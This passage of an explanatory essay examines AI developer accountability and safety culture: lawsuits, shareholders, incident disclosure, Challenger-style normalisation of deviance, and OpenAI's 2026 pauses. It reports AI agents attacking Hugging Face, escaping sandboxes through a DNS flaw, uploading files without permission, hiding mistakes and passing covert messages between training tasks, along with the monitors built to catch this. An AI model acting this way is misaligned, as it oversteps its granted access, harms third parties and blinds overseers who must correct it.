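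California then sued OpenAI. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

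OpenAI also asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply, but might also be necessary.

### What lawsuits can do

Courts give the public the most complete way to hold AI developers to account. A court can compel a developer to hand over evidence and its executives to answer questions under oath, and it can enforce its judgement. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states did so in October. Boone reports that these states accuse OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults through ChatGPT, which they say gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people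 to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

Most lawsuits never reach a judgement. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI over her son's death to proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Other families also sued. In November the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, very probably in part because of the lawsuits. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the company was to blame.

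Character.AI, once valued at a billion dollars, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In early December, the company announced a winning bid of just over $32 million for its platform. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share what remains with its other creditors.

The same problem would be far worse after a catastrophe. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $50 trillion of harm, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent that harm. If humans went extinct, no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. If humans permanently lost control of AI, any surviving court might be unable to enforce its orders.

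Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. If one in 10,000 break-ins like OpenAI's led to a disaster costing $50 trillion, each break-in would carry an expected cost of $5 billion, which a large company could pay while it is still in business.

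Weil's proposal would be hard to apply because nobody knows whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million, and the lower figure would reduce the expected cost to $5 million. The US Supreme Court also held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation for the actual harm, which would normally limit them to $90 million for a break-in that did $10 million of damage. Legislators could set penalties for near misses in a statute, so that courts wouldn't have to estimate the risk in each case.

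California's lawsuit avoids some of these limits because Bonta is also asking the court to order changes. He argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. A judge who agreed could order the company to test models more safely without waiting for a larger disaster.

The fines in California's lawsuit against OpenAI may be small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of its unfair competition law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations.

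### What shareholders can do

Members of the public can buy shares in a listed company, question its directors at the annual meeting and vote to replace them. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public leaves them very little of this power. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

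Public investors can therefore lose every vote even if they all agree. They can still sell their shares, and they can sue if the company misleads them about its finances or major risks. Both actions have real consequences for Anthropic, but they protect investors' money, which may not protect the public from a catastrophe.

Giving shareholders more power wouldn't necessarily make Anthropic safer. Many investors want faster growth, and a board that can ignore them may find it easier to delay a dangerous model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could hold the company accountable for safety, since the trustees don't profit directly from its shares. But the public doesn't choose the trustees and can't remove them, and the company can amend the trust's powers.

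### Whether disclosure rewards silence

Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that disclose incidents voluntarily attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out is an example, although OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long because Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

A developer can have a strong financial incentive to hide an incident that nobody else knows about. In a hypothetical case, disclosing the incident would cost the developer $50 million in lost business and legal fees, while staying silent would carry a 20% chance of exposure. Silence would have the lower expected cost unless exposure cost more than $250 million (0.2 × $250 million = $50 million). SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would barely affect the decision, even if the law covered the incident. But if better whistleblower protection raised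 the chance of exposure to 60%, disclosure would have the lower expected cost once exposure cost more than about $83 million.

Governments can also make it less risky for companies to report their mistakes. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI could reveal many near misses that developers now keep to themselves, but it would sacrifice some accountability, because the public couldn't identify the companies involved. That trade-off seems worthwhile for an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails, but it would be wrong for an attack on another company, whose customers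 deserve to know who was responsible.

### Whether scorecards measure paperwork

A developer can write a good safety policy and not follow it. Scorecards rely heavily on published documents and on what companies tell the graders, so they may reward well-written policies more than safe practices. SB 53 has the same weakness. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with it.

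Paperwork can still be useful because it gives others something to check. Bonta's case against OpenAI depends partly on the company's public assurances that it ran its tests under strict control. Without those assurances, he would find it harder to argue that OpenAI had deceived the public. Companies may respond by promising less, which would be consistent with the weakened pause commitments that the Future of Life Institute found. A law that sets minimum promises would prevent this, but SB 53 lets developers decide what to promise.

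The more direct solution is for outsiders to inspect what developers do. California has created a voluntary system of government-approved auditors, whose reports could count in a company's favour if someone sues it, Moses explains. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies to recommend whether outside checks should become mandatory, and whether auditors should work inside the companies. However, if developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the next contract, a problem long known in accounting. California has passed a law to register AI auditors and set rules on their independence, but it doesn't start until 2029.

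## A culture of responsible AI development

Auditors see only part of what an AI company does, so safety depends heavily on how its staff behave when nobody is checking. Safety culture means the shared habits and values that lead an organisation to prioritise safety even then.

### What safety culture means

The term "safety culture" comes from a 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. On 26 April that year, operators in Soviet Ukraine were testing a reactor at very low power, with several of its protective systems switched off. When they tried to shut it down, a surge of power destroyed it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give nuclear safety the attention it deserves as an overriding priority.

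Safety culture is different from following rules. *Chernobyl*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, recounts the argument that on several vital points the operators broke no rule because none had been written. Nobody had told them how dangerous this type of reactor was at low power.

A safety culture is also different from compliance and public relations. Suppose an AI company requires someone to watch every overnight training run. It complies if there is a name on the rota, and its press office can truthfully say that people watch its models around the clock. The company's culture matters when the engineer on duty sees a model do something odd that no rule covers. In a good safety culture, she stops the run, and her manager thanks her even if it was a false alarm that cost $2 million.

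According to nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein advised people studying a culture to look for conflicts between what an organisation says it values and what it does. If the company above praises caution on its website but passes over the engineer for promotion, her colleagues will learn what it values from the promotion decision rather than the website.

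### The normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that gas sometimes damaged the O-rings, even though the design was supposed to prevent this. They investigated each time and tried to fix the problem, for instance with heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely.

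The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way small departures from a standard come to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet, with each one making the next easier to accept. The publisher's description of her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* stresses that she found a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. She also found that knowledge was scattered among groups that kept it to themselves, according to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety.

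A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger disaster. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. They didn't have enough data to persuade managers, who in effect expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe. NASA made many reforms afterwards, but in 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck it. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

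Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company disclosed the incidents in September 2026, the earliest from the previous October. Models had uploaded files to public websites without asking, hidden their mistakes and used an internal software store to pass messages between training tasks that should have been separate. In July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face used the same store as a message board. It would be normalisation of deviance if staff saw the earlier cases and dismissed them because they did little harm. If nobody noticed them at the time, the problem was poor monitoring. OpenAI told Axios that it had lacked sufficient security controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected, but this doesn't establish whether staff had noticed the earlier cases.

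### How caution can survive competition

Even a company with an excellent safety culture has rivals. Whether caution can last depends on what each developer expects the others to do. In the following invented game, two developers each choose between caution and racing, and higher numbers are better for the developer making the choice:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is cautious | 4 | 0 |
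| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both are cautious, because they can sell safe products without the danger and expense of a race. But a developer that is cautious while its rival races gets nothing. Economists call this an assurance game. Another example is the stag hunt, which Landemore and Tang compare to the AI race. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be cautious, caution is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2, so caution is better only if *p* is above two thirds.

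The public can change the payoffs:

| Change to the game | Caution is better if the chance of a cautious rival is above |
|---|---|
| none | 67% |
| public disapproval costs any racing developer 1 | 33% |
| customers worth 1 leave a racing developer for a cautious rival | 33% |
| both of these | 0% |
| racing ahead of a cautious rival is worth 5 instead of 3 | caution is never better |

Customers have less power when both developers race, since they have no cautious company to switch to. Researchers who join a cautious rival have the same effect as customers who switch to it, but researchers can also refuse to work for either company. Their refusal hurts every racing developer, much as disapproval does.

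The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does, so trust no longer helps. Disapproval could turn it back into an assurance game, but only if it lowered a racing developer's payoff by more than 1. If it lowered the payoff by 1.5, for example, caution would be better whenever the rival was more than 50% likely to be cautious.

Caution is also harder to sustain when there are more developers. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of being cautious, and one developer racing is enough to spoil caution for the rest. The chance that all four rivals are cautious is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just below the threshold in the original game.

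Nobody knows which game frontier developers are playing. OpenAI's leaders seem to think it is close to an assurance game. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports their argument that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and that shared rules would let each company know what its rivals had to do. But if the first company to automate AI research expects to leave everyone else behind, the gain from racing while others hold back could be enormous, and public disapproval would probably be too weak to offset it. Developers would then need enforceable rules and a way to check that rivals were obeying them.

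### How other professions made norms

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the research that the Cambridge residents later reviewed. As far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, such as using only bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health then made similar guidelines a condition of its grants.

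Asilomar is a good precedent for a pause, but conditions were favourable because the field was small, companies had hardly entered it, and one funder could cut off scientists who ignored the rules. AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in 2017 and drew up 23 principles, including that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, both signed. But no funder was prepared to enforce the principles, and the race to develop AI continued.

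The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They and their successors worked on technical problems such as detecting secret nuclear tests, and they probably helped prepare the way for the 1963 treaty that banned most tests, but they did not stop the arms race. A fairly close equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023. In Beijing in 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their proposals don't bind any government or company.

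Engineers have codes of ethics, and many also need licences. The code of America's National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. A licence makes such a code easier to enforce. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri took away the licences of two engineers responsible for the design. A licence can also strengthen the position of an engineer who refuses to approve a bad plan, because the employer can't have an unlicensed colleague sign it instead.

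AI has professional codes of ethics but no licences. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, tells its members to avoid harm, but people can train a frontier model without joining it. American states introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most American engineers who work for manufacturers don't need a licence, so licensing in AI would have to cover company staff to make a difference.

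### Staff as a link between the public and companies

Employees hear what friends and family think of their work, and they can press their employer to change it. In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Their letter said that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen employees resigned. Google later let the contract expire.

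The protesters had an advantage because Google was competing fiercely for AI researchers and the contract was small, reportedly worth at least $9 million to a company with more than $100 billion in annual revenue. A frontier model is worth far more to its developer than that contract was to Google. Google has since become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it fired about 50 workers, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government.

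Staff at several companies have protested since then. In 2025 about 300 people at Google DeepMind in London reportedly sought to join a union, partly because Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. That month, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting their competitor Anthropic, which had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the company's own agreement with the military.

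These protests concerned specific uses of AI. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July statement, came closer to the risk of catastrophe, but its request was to governments, and the companies could support it without giving anything up. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls "pacing" the blander term the frontier companies had settled on, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but neither was stopping.

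Resigning can harm the cause as well as the person who resigns. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a dangerous project and 10 of them resign, the share of objectors falls from 20% to about 11%. Those who stay may also find it harder to speak up. But people who leave can talk more freely, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September.

Researchers who refuse together would put more pressure on a company than the same number leaving one by one, as long as the company still needs them, which may not last. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, reports that OpenAI's AI agents can already do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Lehane presents this as a reason for new laws, but it also means a company could eventually carry on without the researchers who object.

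### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI's pauses are the best recent evidence on whether a frontier developer will give up speed for safety. After the Hugging Face attack in July, the company stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

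These measures were expensive, so they are better evidence of a safety culture than a slogan. But OpenAI took them after its agents had attacked another company, and it had legal and commercial reasons to avoid a second attack.

A slightly shorter but broader halt followed in September. During a training task that involved searching for information, an AI agent found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

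The delay deserves more attention than it got. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of an alert about a critical security boundary. If an unauthorised internet connection counted as such an alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. Safety culture matters in moments like this because the rule existed, but somebody still had to act on it.

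According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company now trains frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if its monitoring system detects that a model has got online. A central control can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide whether to give the order, which was the problem in September, but the automatic stop should help with that.

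OpenAI divides its safeguards into three stages:

- During research, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.
- When employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI therefore depends more on the model's alignment, and it tests this first.
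- After public release, it also investigates users who try to misuse the model.

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, leaves the final decision to people with a strong interest in moving ahead. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), however, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to agree that its directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety.

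OpenAI also lets any employee report suspected misaligned behaviour for possible publication. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a small investigation within 12. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders, as Fried and Sabin report. Open reporting like this could counter normalisation of deviance by treating small failures as worth discussing. But the deadlines are voluntary, and the company can delay publication for legal or security reasons.

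In September, OpenAI also called for developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. This would reverse the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers couldn't meet, which was to show that the launch was unsafe. However, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the company doesn't claim to have reached that standard.

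### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models on 14 September 2026. It would require them never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model should also count any violation of the code as a failure, even if it finishes its task. This is a sensible response to models that break rules to reach a goal.

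Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft has invited the public to comment on a 37-page draft code, which should guide models from 2027. But the code covers only how models behave, and a company can give its models excellent rules while punishing an engineer who wants to delay a launch. It is also too early to compare the code with the behaviour of a model developed under it.

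### What an outsider can verify

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements that companies' policies share. Anyone can read these policies, but it is much harder to check whether a company has actually stopped. In September, news reports linked OpenAI's second pause to its agents' behaviour on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed those incidents on 25 September. In November, OpenAI dated the pause from 20 September and blamed the unauthorised internet connection. The two accounts may describe different steps in one decision, but outsiders had no independent way to tell.

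Outsiders can test a model without seeing a company's secrets. In a 2026 pilot, the research institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that Google could not read, while the model's inner workings stayed hidden from AVERI. Both sides approved the code, and the encrypted questions and model were brought together inside a secure part of Google's system, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This method prevents a company from preparing its model for the questions, but it doesn't show whether staff would dare to report a bad result.

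In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), at least one company said that outside safety tests of its model finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Such tests can protect customers, but they come too late to protect against what the model might do on the company's own network.

The most informative outside work relies on access that companies grant voluntarily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI, and decided which of that information METR could publish. In November, OpenAI began letting four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work on its premises. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication.

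These projects mainly assess models, safeguards and monitoring. An independent study of safety culture would also need to ask large numbers of staff, in confidence, whether they had ever kept quiet about a danger and what happened to colleagues who spoke up. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia interviewed NASA staff and concluded that the organisation's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. AI companies could let outsiders survey their staff every year, without waiting for a disaster, and publish the results even if unflattering.

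Without such a study, the public can look for actions that require a company to give something up. Delaying a product, disclosing a mistake that nobody else had found, or promoting someone who stopped a launch would each be better evidence of a responsible culture than a statement of values.

### Whether voluntary ethics keeps the law away

Critics suspect that companies adopt voluntary standards to persuade governments that laws are unnecessary. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019, after serving on a group that wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. He had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He complained that the group had removed the term under pressure from members close to industry, and he called the result "ethics washing".

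The history of recombinant DNA research gives the charge some support. In 1977 members of the US Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied against them, pointing to the guidelines that came out of the Asilomar conference, and none became law. The guidelines worked well enough, partly because the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared. It would be unwise to rely on the same luck with AI. But voluntary standards don't always prevent legislation. Five years after Metzinger's complaint, the EU passed its AI Act, which bans several uses of AI outright.

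Defenders of a voluntary safety culture reply that laws work badly when the people inside companies are unwilling to follow them. Volkswagen had to meet strict limits on exhaust fumes, but its engineers wrote software that recognised an official test and reduced emissions only while the test lasted. The company put this software in about 11 million cars before it admitted the deception in 2015. AI developers could deceive inspectors more easily, because they understand their models far better than any government does. Legislators also can't write a rule for everything unexpected a new model might do.

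This reply shows that laws need a good safety culture behind them, but not that such a culture can replace laws. The Volkswagen case is also a reason not to trust companies, since outside researchers exposed the fraud by testing the cars on real roads.

OpenAI now supports both legal requirements and better practices inside companies. Lehane writes that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" for managing severe risks, and he asks Congress for mandatory national requirements and companies for better internal practices. In September he endorsed four California bills, but the legislature had already passed them. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, however, has helped fund Leading the Future, which campaigned against the sponsor of New York's law on frontier models. Brockman's donations are his own, not OpenAI's, but voters can reasonably judge the company's request for regulation by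 whether its leaders support bills while legislators can still reject them.
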